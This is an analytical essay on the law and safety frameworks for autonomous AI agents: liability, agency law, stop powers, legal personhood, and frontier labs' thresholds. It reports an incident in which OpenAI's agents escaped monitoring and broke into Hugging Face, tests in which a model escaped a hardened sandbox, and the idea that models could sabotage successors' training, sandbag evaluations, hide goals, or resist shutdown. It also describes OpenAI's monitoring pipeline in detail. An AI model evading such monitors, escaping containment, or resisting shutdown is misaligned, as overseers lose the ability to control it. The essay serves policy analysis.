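Autonomy matters more under some kinds of legal duty than others. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) compares duties to achieve a result with duties to take care. Data-protection law and British financial regulation mostly impose the first kind, so in theory the reason for a failure is irrelevant. Rules for online platforms mostly impose the second. A platform must look for risks and reduce them, but it does not necessarily break the law whenever something harmful gets through.

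Suppose a bank's AI agent decides by itself to send a customer's records to a marketing firm. Under EU data-protection law, the bank is responsible because it decides why and how to process the data, and choosing an agent that makes such decisions is part of deciding how. Reed and colleagues report a case in which the Dutch tax authority's automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that it was not responsible because no human had personally decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data-protection regulator dismissed the argument.

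Even duties of result are less strict in practice than on paper. Regulators publish guidance on how to comply, and their enforcement policies are often more lenient toward firms that followed it. Reed and colleagues describe the resulting standard as something like "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but less than absolute.

Duties of care leave more room for argument about autonomy, because they usually depend on whether someone could have foreseen the harm. If nobody could have predicted what an agent did, a firm may argue that it was not careless. I expect this defence to weaken as agents become familiar.

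A firm that knows its agent sometimes acts unpredictably can foresee some kind of trouble, even if it can't foresee the exact mistake, and it can limit what the agent can spend or delete.

Reed and colleagues also point out that firms have an incentive not to monitor their agents closely. Close monitoring produces evidence of what a firm knew and when, which may help to prove that it should have acted, whereas a firm that barely monitors can plead ignorance. A duty to keep records would remove much of that advantage, and it could apply to any software that acts without approval.

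### Gaps further up the chain

Holding the business responsible leaves open what the companies behind the agent are liable for. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. These gaps exist partly because one company trains a model, a second adapts it for a particular trade, and a bank or shop uses it. The person harmed may have dealt only with the bank or shop.

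The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how a particular bank will use it, and the bank may never hear about those weaknesses. Reed and colleagues add that some risks arise only when the parts interact, so nobody in the chain knows about them until the agent is running. They would keep the business using the agent as the main responsible party but give the others duties that match their knowledge and control. The UK regulators' paper sketches a similar division, in which model providers help with monitoring and emergency controls, though a role in preventing harm does not by itself create a duty to compensate victims.

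The European Commission has withdrawn a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove what caused their loss. In the podcast interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the case for trying again. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to write into national law, fills some of these gaps. It treats software as a product, so someone injured by a defective program does not have to prove carelessness. But it does not cover purely financial losses, the kind a shopping or trading agent is most likely to cause.

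The United States relies more heavily on lawsuits. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt existing law covers agents that go rogue. Aguirre's proposal for strict liability would fill part of this gap, and it is one of the few schemes in which autonomy would directly change the kind of liability.

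### What agency law offers

Lawyers had a theory of agents long before programmers did. In the common law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person, the *principal*, under that person's control. Riedl and Desai (2025), a computer scientist and a law professor at Georgia Tech, ask in *AI Agents and the Law* how much of this theory is useful for software.

The closest match concerns incomplete instructions. Suppose a manager tells an assistant to send a document by overnight mail and spend no more than $100. The manager hasn't named a courier, so the assistant has *implied authority* to choose any reasonable one, such as a $95 service over a $75 one that seems less reliable. An assistant who spends $150 has exceeded that authority and may have to pay the extra $50. AI developers have the same problem because nobody can list everything an agent should and shouldn't do. They usually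 train models to behave in line with human values, which Riedl and Desai compare to teaching an agent the limits of its implied authority.

Two other parts of agency law have no real equivalent in the standard theory of software agents. One is *loyalty*. For example, a shopper asks a software agent for an item under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The shopper got what they asked for and may never learn of the lower price, but a human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty.

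The other is *disclosure*. A seller dealing with an agent needs to know whether there is a principal, and who it is, to judge whether the principal can pay. If a human agent hides the principal, the law makes the agent a party to the contract, so the seller has someone to sue. An AI agent has no money of its own and cannot take on that role.

Riedl and Desai use agency law as a list of problems to solve and do not propose applying it directly. An agency relationship requires both sides to agree to it, and software cannot agree. Agency law also relies on penalties. A human agent who cheats may lose pay, owe damages or go to prison, but software has no reason to fear any of these. Noam Kolt reaches a similar view in *Governing AI Agents*. He uses agency law to identify problems such as unequal information and excessive discretion, but finds that its usual remedies fit AI badly.

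In their longer article, Desai and Riedl find a partial substitute in online shopping. An agent can buy blueberries from a shop only if the shop's software accepts the order, and the shop can refuse orders from agents that do not identify their users. This could make disclosure more reliable among machines than among people. It works best for ordinary purchases, where both sides want the sale to go through properly. It offers less protection against an agent that breaks into a system, since the owner never agreed to deal with it.

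*Towards Agentic AI Governance* notes that this approach relies on common law and leaves out civil, religious and customary law, which also limits where it applies.

### Is an AI agent like an employee?

A firm is responsible for its staff, even though they choose their own methods and sometimes surprise their employer. Regulators could treat AI agents the same way. Reed and colleagues take this idea seriously because they distinguish *goal autonomy*, which only the human user has, from *solution autonomy*, the agent's freedom to choose the means. Solution autonomy is close to operational autonomy. Most employees have it too, since they don't choose the company's aims but do decide how to carry out much of their work.

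They think the comparison fails because agents are harder to predict than staff:

- An agent does not reason as a person does. It imitates reasoning about causes, and may mistake a correlation for a cause.
- An agent that another company built may accept risks its user would not, and the difference can be hard to detect or correct.
- When an agent explains a decision, the explanation may be plausible without being the real reason.

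An agent may also recruit other, untrustworthy agents. These are good reasons for caution, but Reed and colleagues do not measure whether agents surprise their users more often than employees surprise their managers. People also misjudge causes and give false explanations. The stronger reason for caution is that managers have long experience with human mistakes and much less with mistakes made by agents.

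The comparison also fails for a legal reason. In English and American law, an employer is usually liable for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful. This *vicarious liability* requires a wrong by an employee, and software cannot commit one because the law does not treat it as a person. Someone harmed by software therefore has to show that the firm itself broke a duty or that the product was defective. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the cyclist can recover from the driver's blameless employer. A cyclist hit by a delivery robot might have a harder case, unless a special rule applies.

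Lawmakers can hold the user of an automated system to the transactions it makes without making the system a legal person. The United Nations' model law on automated contracts does this, as Reed and colleagues describe it, unless the other party knew, or should have known, that the system was acting in a way its user did not intend. If a hotel's AI agent offers a room at £90 instead of £110, the guest can probably keep the bargain, but at 90p the guest should have realised that something was wrong. The rule protects people who deal with an agent in good faith, without requiring anyone to decide how autonomous the agent was.

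### Ordering an agent to stop

A principal can also dismiss a human agent. The equivalent for AI is the power to stop the system, and Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that the law has barely worked out who holds that power. A court can issue an *injunction*, an order to do something or stop doing it, but the order binds only people and companies, which can be punished for contempt of court if they ignore it. An injunction can therefore stop an AI system only if the company is able to carry it out.

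The Hugging Face break-in shows how that can fail. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, Hugging Face could not have told a judge which company to restrain. Perez adds that when agents run across several companies' systems, stopping them in one place may leave the activity running elsewhere.

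Perez compares this with an escalator, where the danger is visible and anyone can press the red stop button without expertise or permission. Yet in February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a Massachusetts station for more than twenty minutes while riders passed him, before an employee stopped it. He later died. A working button is not enough if nobody takes responsibility for pressing it. With an AI agent, the law also has to settle what evidence justifies a stop, whose knowledge counts, and when the system may start again.

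Perez studied how often people stop harmful AI by having two language models from different laboratories independently classify about 1,400 reported incidents, using rules fixed in advance. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis, no one stopped the AI. Where a stop had been possible but did not happen, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional in cases of informational, economic or social harm, and mostly technical in cases involving agents or physical harm.

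The 80% figure probably overstates how often stopping fails in general, because a system that someone stops in time may never cause a reportable incident. The difference between kinds of system is more useful. If the obstacle with agents is mostly technical, giving courts new powers will help less than requiring companies to build agents they can stop.

Perez also examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven had binding requirements on stopping a system, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop or when operation could resume. The EU AI Act requires a stop button or something similar for high-risk systems, so that duty depends on how a system is used and would not apply to every agent. The United States has no federal law on the subject. Perez proposes a duty to maintain a way to stop an agent at each point where it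 can be halted, plus emergency powers over the infrastructure it runs on.

This is the best case so far for giving agents some legal treatment of their own. A chatbot that only produces text stops when its provider switches it off, but an agent may have left scheduled jobs, orders or copies of itself on other systems. But the relevant feature is how far an agent's actions reach, and that could differ greatly between two equally autonomous agents.

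### The rise and fall of electronic personality

If an agent acts by itself and no company seems clearly at fault, one response is to make the agent liable. That requires giving it *legal personality*, the capacity to hold rights and duties, which lets it own property, make contracts and be sued.

In a February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robots, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider several solutions to the liability problem, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The most controversial was to eventually give at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots a special legal status as "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused.

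The Parliament explicitly linked the idea to autonomy in its resolution, reasoning that the more autonomous robots are, the less they can count as simple tools in the hands of others. But it described a robot's autonomy as purely technological, a matter of how well the robot can make decisions and act on them without outside control, and its description did not include a robot choosing its own purposes.

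More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected in a 2018 open letter that the proposal overestimated what robots could do. The Commission did not propose electronic personality. In October 2020 the Parliament itself abandoned the idea, stating in a resolution on civil liability for AI that it was unnecessary to give AI systems legal personality.

Giving robots legal personality would have been a weak way to compensate victims. Suppose a warehouse robot with legal personality injures a visitor, who wins £200,000 in damages, but the robot owns only £5,000. The visitor gets £5,000 unless someone else has to pay the rest. Compulsory insurance would solve that problem, but the law can require insurance without legal personality, as it already does for cars. Personality adds nothing for the visitor, and it could free the robot's owner from liability.

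Desai and Riedl also warn that talking about software as if it were human could lead to legal personality for software, and with it a shield against liability. Air Canada's argument was an early attempt at such a shield. A similar criticism published on AIhub is that describing functional independence as moral agency helps companies deflect responsibility.

### Person autonomy and machine autonomy

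The dispute over legal personhood depends on which kind of autonomy people mean. *Machine autonomy* is much the same as operational autonomy. *Person autonomy* is closer to goal autonomy but more demanding, because it usually includes the ability to understand reasons and answer for one's choices.

Machine autonomy is a poor argument for legal personality. A thermostat has some autonomy, and a trading program has a great deal. Anyone who concludes that a program deserves the status of a person because it works unsupervised is using "autonomy" in one sense in the premise and another in the conclusion.

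Person autonomy is a better argument for legal personhood, but the law does not require it either. A newborn is a legal person although it cannot govern itself, and so is a company, although it can act only through people. New Zealand has given legal personality to a river. Lawmakers grant the status because it is useful or because they think someone is owed it, so they could give it to a simple program and withhold it from a much more capable one.

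This leaves room for arguments that depend on high capability. Samir Chopra and Laurence White concluded in 2011 that the law would eventually need to accept legal personality for agents as they became more independent. More recently, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib have argued for giving AI legal rights once it reaches general intelligence. Desai and Riedl cite the pair's *AI Rights for Economic Flourishing* (2025) as an example of the approach they reject. Salib and Goldstein's earlier paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argues that an AI with its own goals has little to lose by resisting people who may switch it off whenever they like. If it could own property and enforce contracts, it would have something to gain from cooperating.

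That is a version of the threshold view, but capability alone does not support it. An AI that was better than people at every task but wanted only to complete its assignments would have no interests for property rights to protect. The argument also requires goal autonomy, for which the 2026 testing incidents provide only weak evidence, and it assumes that people could hold such an AI to its agreements. Desai and Riedl's objection is stronger for current agents, because the company that made an agent is the most likely to benefit from making it a legal person.

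### American states rule it out

Several American states have pre-emptively ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 against granting personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects or features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah barred government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI in 2024.

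These laws make no exception for highly autonomous or highly capable systems, so the classification has no effect on them. They also do little to settle who is liable for harm. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 went further, proposing to hold the people and companies behind AI systems responsible for harm. It also proposed to declare the systems non-sentient and bar them from owning property. A state could change these rules by passing another law, and a ban in Utah does not bind a court in another country.

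### Which legal results depend on autonomy?

Some rules, such as the FCA's expectations for agents, depend on what a system does, regardless of how autonomous it is. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that technology companies could come under British financial regulation as their products become able to arrange loans, make payments or invest for consumers. An agent that arranges a mortgage might fall under those rules even if the customer approves every step, while one that only explains mortgages might not.

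Businesses that spoke to the UK regulators wanted something similar, according to the law firm Wiggin's summary of their views. They preferred duties based on what a system does, its level of autonomy and the risk, rather than a rule that sorts tools into agentic and non-agentic. Businesses have an interest in flexible rules, but the example of the refund script that is not quite an agent supports their view.

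| Legal question | Does autonomy change the answer? |
|---|---|
| Is a business responsible to customers for its agent? | No |
| Did it break a duty to achieve a result? | Rarely, though regulators may be lenient about isolated failures |
| Did it take enough care? | Yes, by degree, because less supervision calls for stronger safeguards |
| Does the developer owe the victim anything? | Sometimes, if autonomy makes the harm harder to foresee or trace |
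| Is the person in a self-driving car its driver in law? | Yes, in Britain, if the car also has authorisation |
| Can a court order a company to stop its agent? | No, but autonomy and reach can make the order harder to carry out |
| Can an AI be a legal person? | No, under the laws described here |

Human-level performance matters only in the row on self-driving cars. For other agents, a business cannot escape responsibility by showing that its software is better than its staff, although the software's good record might help to prove that the business took care.

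## What does the classification change in safety rules for advanced AI?

Courts mostly deal with harm after it happens. The companies that build the most capable models also have their own rules for acting earlier, when a model might help cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2023, the companies' rules treated autonomy as a danger in itself. The companies have since replaced that category with tests for particular things an autonomous model might do.

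### Autonomy as a risk category

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed "model autonomy" as one of four risks to track, alongside cyberattacks, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI graded model autonomy on a four-level scale.

| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions on explicit instruction |
| Medium | Chain varied actions together and acquire resources, for instance by renting a server or completing a paid freelance job, or do well-specified coding tasks on a small practice project |
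| High | Do open-ended machine-learning work on a real company's code that would be a significant step towards improving itself |
| Critical | Survive and copy itself at a profit with minimal human instruction, or steal its own weights past current security, or do AI research entirely by itself |

Under these rules, OpenAI could not release a model that still scored above medium once safeguards were in place, or continue developing one that still scored above high.

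Each level described what a model can do, so this was a scale of capability. The scale also combined abilities that need not go together. For example, a model could be excellent at improving training code but hopeless at earning money or hiding from its owners.

Anthropic's first policy, also from 2023, had a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation", which roughly means a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and keep running when people try to stop it. Reaching the threshold automatically triggered stricter safeguards.

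### How the companies took the category apart

In October 2024, Anthropic turned the replication threshold into a "checkpoint", which would lead to more testing and faster preparation but no automatic safeguards. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it chose the original trigger while it was still working out what the threats were. It later decided that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not call for the stricter safeguards. It also added a threshold for AI research, which it split in March 2025 into one for automating the work of a junior researcher and one for dramatically speeding up progress.

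OpenAI dropped model autonomy as a tracked category in April 2025, but it went on tracking one part of it. OpenAI divided the old category into three:

- *AI self-improvement* is the ability to speed up AI research. It became a tracked category, so a model that reaches a set level needs safeguards.
- *Long-range autonomy* is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, sufficient for something as serious as a major cyberattack. It became a research category, which OpenAI studies but does not yet treat as a trigger by itself.
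- *Autonomous replication and adaptation* also became a research category.

To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI thought self-improvement met this standard because a rapid, hard-to-follow acceleration in AI could have irreversible consequences. It thought it didn't yet understand the other two threats well enough to track them. It also pointed out that the tests for self-improvement differ from those for the other two, which is a good practical reason not to give all three a single score.

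Under the split, an agent that could work alone for months but wasn't especially good at biology, hacking or AI research would trigger no safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI does list a safeguards report on misalignment as a potential response to long-range autonomy, but only for a model that also scores high in a tracked category. OpenAI could argue that an agent without those other skills is unlikely to cause harm on the scale the framework covers, which may be true, but the agent could still carry out many long-running frauds.

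Google DeepMind also dropped autonomy as a separate domain. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, defined that domain by a model's ability to acquire resources and run copies of itself. The third version, from September 2025, sets thresholds for accelerating and automating AI research, and deals separately with the possibility that a misaligned model might interfere with its operators' ability to direct it, modify it or shut it down.

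### Autonomy inside other thresholds

Autonomy still matters in these frameworks, but as one part of other risks. In OpenAI's cybersecurity category, a model is "critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems "without human intervention", or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named Astra as the first model to reach this level. In tests, Astra used previously unknown flaws to break out of a hardened browser's protections and take full control of a hardened operating system.

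A model's ability to work alone matters here because skilled attackers are scarce. A model that needed an expert to guide every step would help only people who already had an expert. The same ability would not be a concern in a model that only sorted photographs.

OpenAI's framework also treats a lack of autonomy as a possible reason to consider a model safe. A company can argue that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm because it cannot carry out tasks by itself, or because the surrounding system gives it no way to act. The first argument is about capability and fails once the company trains a model that can carry out such tasks, while the second is about permission and holds for as long as the system's barriers do.

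Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". It requires that people rely heavily on the systems, and that the systems have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity both for working autonomously towards a goal and for subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could commit sabotage that substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems used inside AI companies. Those systems could tamper with their successors' training or with the evidence about their own safety.

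Two of those conditions, reliance and access, concern how people use a model, so the same model would not meet the threshold if a shoe shop used it to answer complaints. Like Aguirre's tiers, the threshold depends on a combination of properties, but it doesn't require general ability or human-level skill.

Human level does appear in Anthropic's threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The threshold is also met if AI progress becomes twice as fast as expected, and twice as fast as any earlier sustained rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Suppose that computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year. Twice the rate means two years of progress in one:

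$$(3 \times 3)^2 = 81$$

The combined improvement would be 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that AI does not meet this second test if it greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays level because something else is slowing it down. AI could therefore do much of a company's research without meeting that test, though the threshold would still apply once AI could replace the whole research staff.

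Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Since rewriting its safety rules in February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. But one of its duties depends on autonomous use. The Risk Report that Anthropic publishes every three to six months must cover any internal model it deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

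### Tools as a trigger

OpenAI's newest safeguards are closer to the subclass view. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped in the Hugging Face incident because it had underestimated what the model could do. A rule that applies only above a certain level of capability works only if someone measures that capability correctly.

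OpenAI responded by basing its safety rules more on whether a model has tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, uses tools in an evaluation or in training by trial and error. For Astra, the rule covers every use of tools. By November, the monitoring covered all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

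The monitoring starts with simple detectors that read the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a small unit of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. That is a substantial increase, and a company could reduce it by monitoring only its strongest models, but it would again be relying on its own estimate of which models those were.

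OpenAI said in August that it needed a broader approach than its current framework and would revise it, although it still used the 2025 thresholds when it assessed Astra. Its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, where they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". This is almost purely the threshold view, since the limit would depend on the gap between machines and people, regardless of how much freedom anyone gave the machines. But it is a proposal for shared standards that no one has to follow yet.

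### METR's review and the argument from weakness

A company can argue that a model is safe because it is too weak to do serious damage. In its policy, Anthropic expects the first safety arguments about misalignment to "rely heavily on capability limitations", but this kind of argument has become harder to make. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

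In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

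A simple calculation shows why the reason for METR's agreement matters:

$$P(\text{sabotage}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

Evidence about motives that is good enough for a weak model can be inadequate for a stronger one, even if the stronger model is no more inclined to cause harm. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a model attempting serious sabotage is somewhere between one in a thousand and one in ten. If only one attempt in 100,000 would succeed, the overall risk is at most one in a million, and the uncertainty about the model's motives hardly matters. If one attempt in ten by a later model would succeed, the same uncertainty leaves the risk somewhere between one in 10,000 and one in 100.

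METR's agreement therefore applies to the models it considered and might not hold for a new one. It might also be hard to tell when it no longer holds. OpenAI treats any single capability test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use models. A model might also deliberately underperform in a test, which OpenAI calls *sandbagging* and lists among its research categories. Anthropic's Risk Reports are three to six months apart, which is a long time at the current pace of progress, although the company has promised separate analyses of models that pose significantly greater risks.

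As capability grows, the case for safety will have to rely more on monitoring, restricted access and evidence about a model's motives, which METR found least convincing. This applies to other developers too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier pilot assessment of the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

The review gives the threshold view some support, because the argument for safety has to change once capability passes a certain point. But that point is where a model could commit sabotage without getting caught, which may come before or after it matches human researchers. Owners can shift that point by giving the model less access or watching it more closely.

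### Two proposals to ban full autonomy

Some researchers would rule out full autonomy in advance instead of waiting for AI to reach a capability threshold. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people increase as users give up more control to an agent. They would avoid agents "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints" and prefer semi-autonomous ones, over which people keep some control. The autonomy they oppose is operational, since an agent can write and run such code in pursuit of a goal that someone else has set.

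The scope of the proposed ban depends on what counts as a predefined constraint. If the term means a fixed list of functions that a developer wrote, an ordinary coding agent is already fully autonomous, because it writes new programs and runs them. If it also includes the agent's permissions and the restrictions of its test environment, the ban covers only agents that can get past those limits, as OpenAI's did. OpenAI had not set out to build such an agent, so a ban on developing them would have had to rely on testing and containment.

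Adewumi and colleagues call a system fully autonomous if it lacks responsible human oversight and has goal autonomy, meaning that it develops its own objectives (the third level on their scale). They stress that they do not oppose other kinds of autonomous AI.

They give twelve arguments, seven of which concern misaligned values. One is that an AI system that learns from examples also learns human faults such as prejudice and deceit. They cite research in which models appeared helpful while secretly pursuing different goals, and warn that such behaviour may surface only after a system is in use. They also reject making the ban temporary, partly because every generation of people has had these faults.

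The two bans would cover different systems. A coding agent that could write and run any program to complete an assigned task might fall under the ban that Mitchell and colleagues propose, but it would not reach Adewumi and colleagues' third level. A system that chose its own research questions but could use only three approved functions would reach that level without running any code of its own.

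Giving up control does not always increase risk. In Claude Code, an automated check replaced most human approvals and stopped more dangerous commands than people had. Mitchell and colleagues could answer that control passed to the check, not to the agent. That answer is a fair defence of banning agents with no effective limits, but it weakens the broader claim that risk rises as users give up control.

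There may also be jobs that an autonomous machine would do better than a person. Adewumi and colleagues discuss Riesen's moral case for fully autonomous weapons that can reliably obey the laws of war. They object that Riesen does not specify whose laws or how anyone would check that the weapons were reliable. The first objection is weaker because every state has accepted the Geneva Conventions. The second supports holding such weapons back until someone can test them, but not banning them permanently.

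The argument that AI needs supervision because it learns prejudice from people has a problem, since the supervisors may have the same prejudice. Supporters of the ban can reply that a supervisor can be held to account, and that one biased system might decide millions of cases. But these are reasons to supervise any system that makes important decisions, including those that never set their own objectives. Adewumi and colleagues use a definition of full autonomy that excludes even the unsupervised second-level weapons they consider an existential threat.

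Competition makes any ban harder to keep. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. This is a serious objection to one company pausing alone, but it supports a ban that binds every developer. Such a ban would need inspectors, and their job would be hard because changing a single setting may be enough to turn a supervised agent into an unsupervised one. They could more easily check how a company uses its agents, perhaps with the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose, than prove that nobody had developed a forbidden one.

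### Five systems and three triggers

A legislature that wants to impose extra safety duties on some AI systems has to decide which ones. An *agent trigger* would cover every AI agent. An *autonomy trigger* would cover every system that works without a person approving or supervising its actions. A *combined trigger* would cover only systems with high autonomy, generality and capability.

The comparison assumes that the robot vacuum infers enough about its surroundings to count as AI. The small model runs in a loop and can change the database without anyone's approval.

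| System | Agent trigger | Autonomy trigger | Combined trigger | Main harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | Caught | Caught | Missed | Damaged belongings, leaked pictures of a home |
| Driverless taxi | Caught | Caught | Missed | Deaths and injuries on the road |
| Frontier chatbot without tools | Missed | Missed | Missed | Help with making weapons, dangerous advice |
| Small model with write access to a company database | Caught | Caught | Missed | Lost, altered or leaked records |
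| Frontier agent doing AI research unattended | Caught | Caught | Caught | Sabotage of later models, break-ins to other systems |

All three triggers miss the chatbot, which is a serious mistake when the risk is weapons. The first threshold in Anthropic's policy covers AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, and OpenAI has a similar one. A chatbot can give this help without autonomy, because the person carries out the steps. The companies' safeguards against this risk include filters on the model's answers and protection against theft of its weights. The EU's compute presumption could still cover the model inside the chatbot, because it applies regardless of autonomy. The combined trigger would also cover the chatbot if the legislature, like Aguirre, counted a model as autonomous when someone could easily make it autonomous.

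The combined trigger misses the taxi because driving is all the taxi can do. That does little harm in Britain, where a separate law requires driverless vehicles to be authorised. In a country without such a law, the taxi would go onto the road with no safety check under the new rules, even though it could kill a pedestrian.

It also doesn't cover the small model with access to the database. If the main concern is a global catastrophe, that is probably right, since the model is too weak to plan one. For the company's customers it is a mistake, because a weak model can delete their records as thoroughly as a capable one. The stakes also depend on what the database holds, since an error in a hospital's drug doses could kill someone, while an error in a list of newsletter subscribers is a nuisance.

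The agent and autonomy triggers have the opposite problem, because they include the vacuum cleaner. Its maker might have to write a long safety case for a machine whose worst likely failure is sending pictures of someone's bedroom to the wrong people, which data-protection law already covers. A definition of agents that required a language model, like the one in *ASTELD*, would exclude the vacuum, but it could also exclude the taxi.

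These two triggers give the same results in the table, but different results when someone adds an approval step. If a clerk had to confirm each change to the database, the small model would still be an agent but would no longer meet the autonomy trigger. That is reasonable if the clerk reads the requests. If the clerk approves everything, customers face nearly the same risk as before, and the law no longer applies.

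The same weakness matters most for the research agent. All three triggers apply to it while it works unattended, but a company could have an engineer approve its work in one batch each morning and call the agent supervised. Only the agent trigger would then apply, even though one approval a day would do little to stop the agent from hiding a flaw in the next model's training code.

Any of these triggers would also have to cover internal testing, because the agents in the Hugging Face incident also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.
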